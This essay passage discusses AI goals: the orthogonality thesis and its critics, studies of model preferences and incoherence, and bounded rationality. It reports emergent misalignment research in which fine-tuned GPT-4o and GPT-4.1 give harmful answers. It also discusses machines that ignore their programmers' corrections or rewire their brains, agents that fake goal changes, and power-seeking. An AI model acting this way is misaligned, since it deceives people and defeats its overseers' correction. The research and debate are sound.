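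Other researchers doubt that these preferences are stable enough to be called preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in how they presented a question could change the values that models expressed. They also reconsidered one of Mazeika and colleagues' most surprising findings, that GPT-4o seemed to value human lives differently depending on the person's country. That finding relied on questions that forced the model to choose, and when the model could also say that it had no preference, it mostly did so.

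A forced choice can turn a tiny bias into what looks like a firm ranking, as when a person who must choose between two identical cups of tea usually takes the one on the right. This explanation is most convincing for outcomes the model ranks close together. It is less convincing for the overall trend towards consistency, because a random bias in each answer would produce more preference cycles.

Short questions about imaginary outcomes also provide little evidence of whether a model sticks to a goal through a long task. Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 5. A model that answers 7 every time has an incoherence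 of 0, and one that answers 3, 5 and 7 has an incoherence of 1. For a model that answers 5, 7 and 9, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 8/3, so its incoherence is 0.4.

The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and other benchmarks. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of size depended on the task, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can give consistent answers about its preferences and still fail unpredictably when it has to take hundreds of steps.

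A model with high incoherence can still have a goal. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bull's-eye scores 1 on this measure, although her target is obvious. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues knew the target because they had trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their systematic error fell faster than their random error, so they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

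## Can any level of intelligence be combined with any goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that, in principle, an agent with more or less any final goal could be intelligent to more or less any degree. He called this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at almost every point on the graph. A chess program is a narrow case, since engineers can replace its goal without changing its search. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another, now the standard example, whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

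Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers think that being rational includes wanting sensible things. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, even though he would mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday came. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the thesis requires only that such a man could be a superb planner.

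The phrase "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version that excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult.

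### Possible, no harder to build, or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims, and different evidence counts against each.

| Claim about a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It is possible | A proof that no intelligent agent could have this goal |
| It is no harder to build than an equally intelligent agent with another goal | Evidence that the goal itself makes the agent slower, longer to write or harder to train |
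| It is likely | Evidence that the methods people use tend to produce other goals |

Bostrom's thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might be difficult in practice, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent.

Yudkowsky also defends the claim about difficulty, which he calls the strong form of the thesis. Judging novels is harder than counting paperclips, so a machine whose goal is good novels needs extra machinery to recognise them. According to the strong form, pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing it. If we measure difficulty by program length, the agent's program should be about as long as the programs for its intelligence and its goal combined.

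*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers treat a claim about what is possible as a claim about what is likely, and attributes this to the name "orthogonality". Many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would make it very unlikely that a capable machine has goals people would welcome. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) illustrates the difference between possible and likely with an example from biology. A species that worked towards its own extinction is possible, but nobody should expect natural selection to produce one.

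### Arguments for the thesis

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that aliens credibly offer a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. So a mind can answer the factual question of which actions lead to how many paperclips, and if someone connects those answers directly to a machine's actions, the machine will seek paperclips.

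This is a good argument that the machine is possible. It also gives some support to the strong form, because the same planning would serve either goal. But it assumes that a machine can learn to answer such questions without needing particular goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, which determine what it learns, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. That may be how intelligence arises in animals, but the people in Yudkowsky's example also evolved, and they could still plan for paperclips.

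Armstrong imagines giving AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, any goal as its reward. AIXI then designs a smaller agent that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. Anyone who thinks some goal is incompatible with intelligence must say that this design would fail. They must also say that a human society with a million years and every incentive could neither build such an agent nor pursue the goal itself. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe, given the goals people have been willing to pursue.

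AIXI is an imperfect example because it maximizes its reward signal, not the number of paperclips in the world. But the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal requires only one suitable design for each goal, and the designs can differ.

Armstrong uses the variety of human goals to argue that people could build machines with a wide range of goals. If we could copy a human mind, or make something like one, we could give a machine the goals of a saint, a serial killer or a conceptual artist. This doesn't show that all these goals would be equally easy to produce.

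*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a system can save computation by building in patterns that come up often in its work, and that a system able to serve any goal equally well would have to give up those savings. Designers therefore have to trade generality against efficiency. This counts against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, but a paperclip maximiser that needs more computation is still possible.

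### Would it discover what is right?

Suppose there are truths about what is right, and nobody can believe one without being moved by it. A mind that learned enough might then end up with good goals wherever it started. The philosopher John Danaher calls this the motivating belief objection in a review that *Superintelligence 9* excerpts. Hume would have rejected it, because he thought that beliefs alone never move anyone. Bostrom wanted a thesis that would survive if Hume was wrong, so he described three ways in which an intelligent agent might escape:

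- It might have some other desire strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs.
- It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.
- It might work so differently from a person that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

Danaher expects a committed believer in moral truth to deny that other desires could outweigh moral beliefs. He thinks it is harder to rebut the suggestion that an agent might never acquire such beliefs, since it may get what it wants without having true beliefs on every subject. He has trouble imagining an agent with nothing like a belief or a desire.

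In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung grants for the sake of argument that moral truths exist and that a superintelligent agent would know them. Dung also grants internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who favoured both could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 41 per cent. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

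Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and can't predict what an agent will do. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to act on them. An internalist accepts that she could exist but says that she isn't sincerely making moral judgements, much as McDowell said that the unmoved guest doesn't really see that the other guest is shy. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, the internalist would say the same about the machine, but that wouldn't have prevented the killing.

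*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) allows that the right combination of realism, internalism and the view that moral judgements are beliefs might force a superintelligent machine to act morally. It argues that the machine would otherwise keep its goal, but admits that this defence is somewhat circular. The defence assumes that stable final goals of any kind are possible, which the combination would rule out.

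One defender of the objection to the orthogonality thesis argues that a mind able to master calculus and logic would also master ethics, and would see that pain on a Tuesday matters as much as pain on a Wednesday. The reply is that reasoning only removes inconsistencies, and a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has none. Many sets of values may be consistent, so consistency can't show which one is true. The defender thinks reasoning can also discover new truths about what is worth wanting. Nagel and the Humeans have long disagreed about this, and building a more powerful planner wouldn't settle it. Even this defender gives the thesis roughly even odds of being true.

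Peter Railton has suggested that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, citing evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung notes that this would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible. Dung also argues that being good at moral reasoning doesn't make an agent care about morality. A paperclip maximiser could write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no reason to change its goal, since changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips.

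That reply works for an agent that already wants only paperclips, but Railton's suggestion is about how agents learn. If a system learns to respond to other people's interests while acquiring its general abilities, it may never reach the state Dung's argument starts from.

### Would it notice that its goal was a mistake?

Another objection doesn't depend on moral truth. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such stories contradict themselves:

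1. A machine that is too intelligent for anyone to stop must know that its own reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. When the programmers protest that the drip is not what they meant, they give it strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
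4. The machine would notice that the doctrine conflicts with what it knows about itself, and would redesign itself to take much more of the context into account.

The usual reply, which *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes to Yudkowsky, is that the machine could believe every word of the protest and still continue. It would know that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it wouldn't have the goal of doing what they want.

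A machine might value only the number of paperclips. One plan makes 1,000, which is all its programmers wanted, and another makes a million. If the programmers explain what they wanted, the machine's beliefs about them become more accurate, but its forecasts for the two plans don't change, so it still ranks the second plan higher. Its ranking didn't depend on a factual error that the explanation could correct. If its goal had been to do what the programmers want, and it had been unsure what that was, the same explanation would have reversed its ranking. Loosemore's argument therefore works for a machine that treats its stated goal as evidence about some further goal, but it doesn't show that every intelligent machine must do so.

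Programmers could try to give the machine that further goal by telling it to do what they mean, but they have to write the instruction into an early version, before the machine is clever enough to interpret it for them. A later version may understand exactly where they went wrong and still act on what they wrote. Yudkowsky's example is an instruction to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, which a powerful machine might fulfil best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would have to rewire them before checking. He is right if the rule about checking takes priority over everything else. If it is only one more quantity to maximise, the machine could still raise that quantity in an unwelcome way.

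Both sides mostly had in mind a goal written by hand. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that today's models learn very early, from human writing, what people mean by "helpful" and "honest". Developers can therefore train a model towards goals it already has the concepts to understand. This may make gross misreadings of those goals less likely, but a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

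### Would competition rewrite its goal?

An agent normally uses its current goal to judge whether to change that goal, so a paperclip maximiser would usually keep its own. In 2020, three researchers pointed out that this reasoning can fail when other agents can see an agent's goal and treat the agent accordingly.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 100 paperclips with Alice's help and 50 without it. Alice will help only if she expects a reward, which would use up 20 paperclips. Once she has helped, rewarding her would reduce the total from 100 to 80, so the maximiser would break its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses, so it makes only 50. But if it visibly rewrites its goal so that it also places a high value on keeping promises, she helps and it makes 80, which is a better result even by its old goal.

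Other changes to an agent's preferences could help it bargain. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would truly rather get nothing than accept less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents make this change, both get nothing.

Under extreme competition, an agent might give up nearly all of its original goal, such as making paperclips. Suppose many agents barely survive, and each depends on partners who favour whoever cares most about cooperating. Each agent gains a little by caring slightly less about paperclips and slightly more about its partners, and any agent that refuses to change dies. The survivors might all end up with almost the same goal. They could try to prevent this by agreeing to limit how much they change, but each would be tempted to cheat.

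The three researchers accept that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *some* environment, but they deny that this holds in *every* environment. A machine far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need others to trust it, so it can keep wanting paperclips. Their argument is therefore about which goals would last in a world with many agents, and it depends on those agents being able to verify one another's goals. An agent does even better if it can pretend to change its goals, so its partners would demand evidence that is hard to fake. Bostrom had already allowed for some of this, noting that an agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal so that others would trust it.

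### Neither independent nor tied

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality and the extreme alternative, that all agents converge on the same final goals as intelligence increases.

One of her arguments is that an agent's intelligence affects how consistent its preferences are likely to be. Fully consistent preferences take too much computation for a limited agent. A more intelligent agent can come closer to them, and the threat of money pumps gives it a reason to. That reason may be weak, since an agent can also avoid money pumps by refusing to trade.

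Taylor's most technical argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Many small programs bet on the statements, and the market prices serve as probabilities. For statements that can never be settled, the probabilities can end up different depending on how the system started, but they still shift over time as the market makes them more consistent with one another. If an agent stored its value judgements in the same way, reflection would keep revising them, although nothing would force two agents to agree. Taylor takes this as evidence that advanced agents will not divide neatly into beliefs that change with thought and values that don't. The method needs far too much computation to be practical, so it is only suggestive evidence about machines that people will actually build.

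Taylor also argues that greater intelligence changes the concepts in which an agent expresses its values, just as learning changed the café agent's concept of coffee. A mind with a much better theory of physics than ours might have no concept of paperclips. Taylor is not satisfied with any known way of translating old values into new concepts. She adds that people who have thought longer about certain puzzles are more likely to accept surprising conclusions, such as that being the same person doesn't depend on having the same atoms. This is weak evidence, because people who already find such conclusions attractive may be more likely to keep thinking about the puzzles.

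She thinks Yudkowsky's story about the aliens supports her side because it replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief about who will pay for them. A more intelligent person would revise that belief, for instance by asking whether the aliens are honest. Her point doesn't affect what the story shows about possibility, since an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake doesn't need to trust anyone.

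Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which would be close to full convergence, but she says she isn't sure what the number measures. Wei Dai replied that aligning machines with human values matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligent machines end up with the same values. On Taylor's view, they don't. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that strange minds are possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect a machine to keep a stupid goal while it becomes radically more capable and reflects on what it wants.

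### What trained models show

Dung observes that engineers can train a system by reinforcement learning to do well on almost any reward function, as long as rewards aren't too rare. Some video-game programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles endlessly instead of playing the game as intended. These programs combine great skill with a pointless goal, if maximising a reward counts as having a goal. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems. If only a few could, general intelligence would restrict an agent's goals.

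Language models have much broader abilities, and researchers can change what a model seems to want with a little extra training, called fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports this effect in roughly 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and about 50 per cent of those from the newer GPT-4.1.

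*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the most informative comparison, in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the change depended on the intention that the examples implied and not on the flawed code alone.

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples makes it act more like the malicious ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this and found a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of harmful training shared. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model with no harmful training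 raised the rate to as high as 45.4 per cent.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those pages didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. To become reliably misaligned, a model may therefore have to learn to answer as a villain rather than just read about one.

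These experiments support the orthogonality thesis only if they change a model's goals and leave its intelligence about the same. A model might also give harmful answers because it has lost ability, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) excludes such answers from its definition of emergent misalignment, and its benchmark measures ability separately. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that some ability does disappear, and that fine-tuning may shift the model's usual character and also make it worse at keeping different characters distinct. Vetter and colleagues brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment by adjusting single features, which suggests that general damage is not the main cause.

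The experiments are fairly good evidence that one design, with much the same knowledge, can support opposite apparent goals. But they test only a small part of Bostrom's claim. The malicious characters come from human writing and have recognisably human goals, so the results are little evidence about goals as alien as counting grains of sand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that the misalignment was broad but varied from one question to another, so it is doubtful that the models had acquired a single new final goal.

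The results are even weaker evidence about which goals are likely. Researchers chose training data that would produce bad behaviour, so the frequency of misalignment in those models is not an estimate of its frequency in models trained to be helpful. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that how far the misalignment spreads also depends on the fine-tuning method. The experiments do show that training on a narrow task can change a model's apparent goals in ways the task doesn't require, so developers can't assume that a model has the goals they intended just because it has learned the task.

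*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a similarly limited conclusion from the thesis itself, which it takes to mean that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. If most final goals would give an agent a reason to seek power, then before deploying a very capable agent, people shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power.

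## Is intelligence purely a logical function?

Bostrom's thesis treats intelligence as something that takes in a goal and returns a plan. In the purest form of this idea, an agent is given a utility function, evidence and a list of options, and intelligence is the ability to compute the right action from them. Logic and probability theory determine that action, which is the one with the highest expected utility given the evidence.

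A LessWrong commenter stated the idea clearly, expecting a general AI to take a mathematical definition of its utility function as input and to choose by computing logical expectations. These are expected utilities that also allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Any suitable formula could serve as the utility function, because the calculation would be the same. The AI would only approximate the answer, probably by random sampling.

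Another participant objected that defining the AI's goal as a person's utility function doesn't tell an engineer how to extract that function from data about the person's brain, even if the engineer has complete data and a simulator that predicts everything the brain will do. The commenter answered that the AI needed only the definition.

The two were discussing different claims. One is that for any goal, evidence and options there is a right action, even if nobody can find it. The other is that intelligent agents succeed by calculating that action, or by doing something close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* makes a similar distinction about arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct sums, but nobody thinks that children add by deriving theorems from them, and nobody would teach them to. Simon contrasted "substantive" rationality, which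 concerns the action a situation calls for, with "procedural" rationality, which concerns how people try to find it. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' summary of one of his lectures suggests that this difference helps explain why economists and psychologists took so little interest in each other's work.

The usual objections to the logical view that concern computation, relevance and emotion count mainly against its claim about minds. Those that concern bargaining, the choice of starting probabilities and the discovery of new options count against both that claim and the specification.

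### Chess and the digits of pi

Chess is a finite game, so either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Logic therefore determines the value of every position. But nobody knows which of these is true, because working backwards from every possible ending would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, as Simon pointed out.

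Kasparov and a beginner both want to win, know the same rules and see the same board, so a perfect calculation from these inputs would give them the same move. Kasparov plays better largely because he knows which few moves are worth examining and can judge a position without following it to the end. The definition of a perfect move leaves out these shortcuts.

Most formal theories of choice assume *logical omniscience*, which means that an agent knows everything that follows from what it already believes and so doesn't need shortcuts to work it out. Since the best chess move follows from the rules, a logically omniscient player who knows the rules knows the best move. Standard probability theory makes the same assumption by giving every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

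Savage noticed the difficulty in 1967. Suppose someone offers you $5 for correctly naming a very remote digit of pi, and computing it would cost $1,000. It makes sense to guess, since a one-in-ten chance of winning $5 is worth 50 cents. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so the theory requires you to already give one digit a probability of 1 and the others 0. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. He suspected that it couldn't, but had no proof.

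Logical induction, the method behind Taylor's argument about changing values, is a partial answer. It treats probabilities as market prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, require that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. A reasoner may therefore give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance until it has worked out the answer.

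The fuller account, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), proves that a computer program can meet this requirement and that its probabilities become consistent in the limit. So it can be reasonable to be uncertain about mathematics, and the commenter's "logical expectations" can have a precise meaning. But these guarantees are mostly about the long run, and they don't determine which moves a chess player with two minutes left should consider.

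### Good enough, or best for this machine

Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for choice by agents with limited information and computing power. His best-known proposal was *satisficing*, in which an agent decides how good an option has to be, searches until it finds one that good, and takes it.

He used the example of selling a house. Suppose one offer arrives each week, and any amount between £200,000 and £300,000 is equally likely. The seller must take or refuse it at once, and each week costs her £2,000. Her best policy is to take the first offer of at least £280,000. If she is offered exactly £280,000, waiting another week gives her a 20 per cent chance of a better offer, which would be £10,000 higher on average, so the expected gain of £2,000 equals the cost of waiting. With this policy, she receives £280,000 on average after costs. A seller who decides that £270,000 is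 good enough receives about £278,300 on average after costs.

Finding the best threshold requires knowing the range of offers, how likely each is, and what waiting costs. The satisficing seller needs only a rough idea of a good price, which she can lower if no offer comes close. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that this continual adjustment might in the long run match the best policy. He valued it because people could do it with little information and a reasonable amount of calculation.

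Other economists kept the assumption of perfect maximisation but included the cost of searching. Simon thought this made the problem harder. A firm has to estimate its costs and its customers' demand, and now it also has to work out whether more accurate estimates would be worth the trouble. It could then estimate the value of that second calculation too, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid this regress by ranking programs instead of actions. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, which no real machine can do except in trivial environments. A program that eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started is possible, but in chess it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could also choose the best way to think about each decision, but making that choice takes time and is often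 harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a *bounded-optimal* program as

the program *l*, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(*l*, M, E),

where V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs the program in a set of environments E. The machine's speed and memory are now part of the problem.

Their main illustration is a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it can use three methods, whose times and expected rewards come from a smaller example of theirs. The quick method takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, the medium one 5 seconds and 0.5, and the thorough one 7 seconds and 0.7. A result that comes too late earns nothing.

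| Time before the next letter | Best method and its value | Best method on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 seconds | Quick, 0.2 | Thorough, 0.7 |
| Exactly 6 seconds | Medium, 0.5 | Thorough, 0.7 |
| Unknown, any time up to 10 seconds equally likely | Medium, 0.25 | Thorough, 0.455 |

In the last row, the thorough method finishes only 30 per cent of letters in time on the slower machine, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium method finishes half of them in time and is worth 0.25. The right program therefore depends on the hardware, even when the goal and the letters are the same.

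Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does as well as any other. Russell and Subramanian constructed such optimal programs only for very simple agents. They had not yet found, for example, the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory.

Adding the machine to the specification's inputs answers the objection from computation, because logic still determines which programs are best. But the best programs don't have to calculate expected utilities, or even contain a utility function. They may consist entirely of shortcuts, and some of their chess moves may be mistakes by the standard of perfect play. In *Humans*, the psychologist Tom Griffiths applies a closely related idea, which he calls resource rationality, to people.

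Bounded optimality also isn't quite the same as intelligence. With four seconds per letter, both sorters in the table run the best program they can, but one scores 0.7 and the other 0.2. If intelligence is the capacity to satisfy preferences, we have to decide whether a slow processor is part of the agent or a constraint on it. People usually count a quick mind as part of someone's intelligence, even though nobody chooses how fast their neurons work.

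### What to ignore

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the *frame problem*, a difficulty in using logic to describe actions. If a robot paints a box, a person takes for granted that the box stays where it is, but a logical system has to derive this from explicit statements. With 50 actions and 100 facts, a programmer might need nearly 5,000 statements about what doesn't change.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the frame problem to raise a broader question in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

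Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach a third robot to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb explodes as well.

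Logicians have largely solved the original problem. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write one rule for each fact. Each rule lists everything that can change the fact, which otherwise stays the same. For 100 facts, 100 rules are enough. The second robot could use these rules to deduce that the walls keep their colour, but the rules wouldn't stop it from considering the walls.

A defender of the specification can reply that irrelevant facts do no harm if computing speed is unlimited. The colour of the walls adds the same amount to the expected utility of every plan, so it cancels out when the robot compares them. With unlimited speed, the second robot would have saved its battery. Dennett's story is therefore an objection to the claim about minds rather than to the specification. Real agents have to ignore nearly everything without first considering it, and a rule that checks each fact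 for relevance still has to consider every fact. Today's language models usually identify the bomb in stories like this one, but they learned what tends to matter from a large amount of human writing, and nobody gave them a general rule for it.

The reply also assumes that the description of the situation includes everything important. If the robot's model doesn't represent what is on the wagon, calculation won't reveal the danger. Simon thought experience largely determines how people describe a problem. In a study he published with DeWitt Dearborn in 1958, executives read the same business case and named the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem with the company's internal organisation.

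In the 1930s, Herbert Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which two city agencies ran together. The agencies' heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims but kept arguing over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how spending affected the shared aim. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children play together with adult help. Each pursued a subgoal that he could connect to his own decisions. Much of their disagreement came from how they represented the problem, though an observer might have concluded that they wanted different things.

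### Decisions without feelings

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people rely on emotion to avoid the fate of Dennett's robots. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory and could list the likely results of different actions. But he could no longer manage his work, and he lost his savings in a business venture that others had warned him against. Damasio noticed that Elliot described his misfortunes without much feeling.

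Another patient with similar damage could reason at length about a choice but had trouble stopping. He spent nearly half an hour comparing two possible dates for his next appointment, considering his other engagements and even the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the brain learns to associate kinds of situations with the bodily changes that accompanied them, and reactivates these associations in similar situations. The result is roughly a gut feeling. The associations depend on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that was damaged in these patients.

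Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing in advance how the decks differ. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* compares the decks.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
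|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. In a 1997 version, the researchers also measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more when about to draw from a bad deck, even before they could say it was bad, but the patients never did. Three of the ten healthy players chose well without ever working out how the game worked, while three of the six patients worked it out and still chose badly.

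This looks like strong evidence that knowing the right answer isn't enough, and that feelings can guide people to it before they know it. Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the second conclusion in 2004. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they thought the original questions were too vague to reveal what players had learned, so they asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average result and how many losses it would give in ten cards. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choices, and their reports favoured the good decks more reliably than their play did. If so, we don't need to assume that bodily signals guided them before they knew which decks were good.

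Another possible explanation for the patients' poor choices is that they had difficulty reversing what they had learned. In the original order of the cards, deck B wins $100 eight times in a row before the first penalty, so a player has to learn that it is good and then unlearn it. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, and patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people.

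Damasio's supporters reply that the hypothesis never required somatic markers to be unconscious or to replace reasoning. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports this defence and adds that other kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is more critical, arguing that there is overwhelming evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions. It treats Damasio's theory as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century one. But even if signals from the body are unimportant, emotional processes in the brain may still help people decide.

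Even if Damasio is right about people, the specification still holds. The table determines which decks have the higher average winnings, and a calculator without feelings would find them after enough draws. Emotion would then be one of the shortcuts that let people decide in the time available, and another kind of mind could use different ones.

It is also unclear what the patients who understood the game had lost. They may have been unable to act on what they knew, which would be a planning failure, or they may have cared less about later losses, which would mean the damage changed their preferences. Their choice of cards fits both explanations, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

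### Where the probabilities start

The expected utility of an action depends on the probability of each outcome given the evidence. To calculate these probabilities, an agent needs a *prior*, the probabilities it starts with before seeing any evidence. Logic requires a prior to be consistent, but many consistent priors are possible.

Suppose the café agent doesn't know how often café A has coffee. Coffee is still worth 10 to it and tea 6, so it should go to A if it thinks the chance of coffee is above 60 per cent. The table shows the chance it gives to finding coffee on its next visit, starting from three different priors.

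| Starting assumption | After one visit, with coffee | After 20 visits, 14 with coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Every frequency of coffee is equally likely | 67%, so go to A | 68%, so go to A |
| The frequency is probably near half, as if the agent had already seen five days with coffee and five without | 55%, so go to B | 63%, so go to A |
| Every sequence of days with and without coffee is equally likely | 50%, so go to B | 50%, so go to B |

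After one visit, the first two agents have the same utilities, evidence and options, but the right action is different for each, so the original specification is incomplete.

The third agent never learns anything, because it assumes that every sequence is equally likely. Whatever has happened so far, half of the remaining sequences have coffee tomorrow. Its assumption looks at least as neutral as the first agent's, and its arithmetic is correct. This is Hume's problem of induction. We can suppose without contradiction that the future will be unlike the past, so logic alone can't show that the future will resemble the past.

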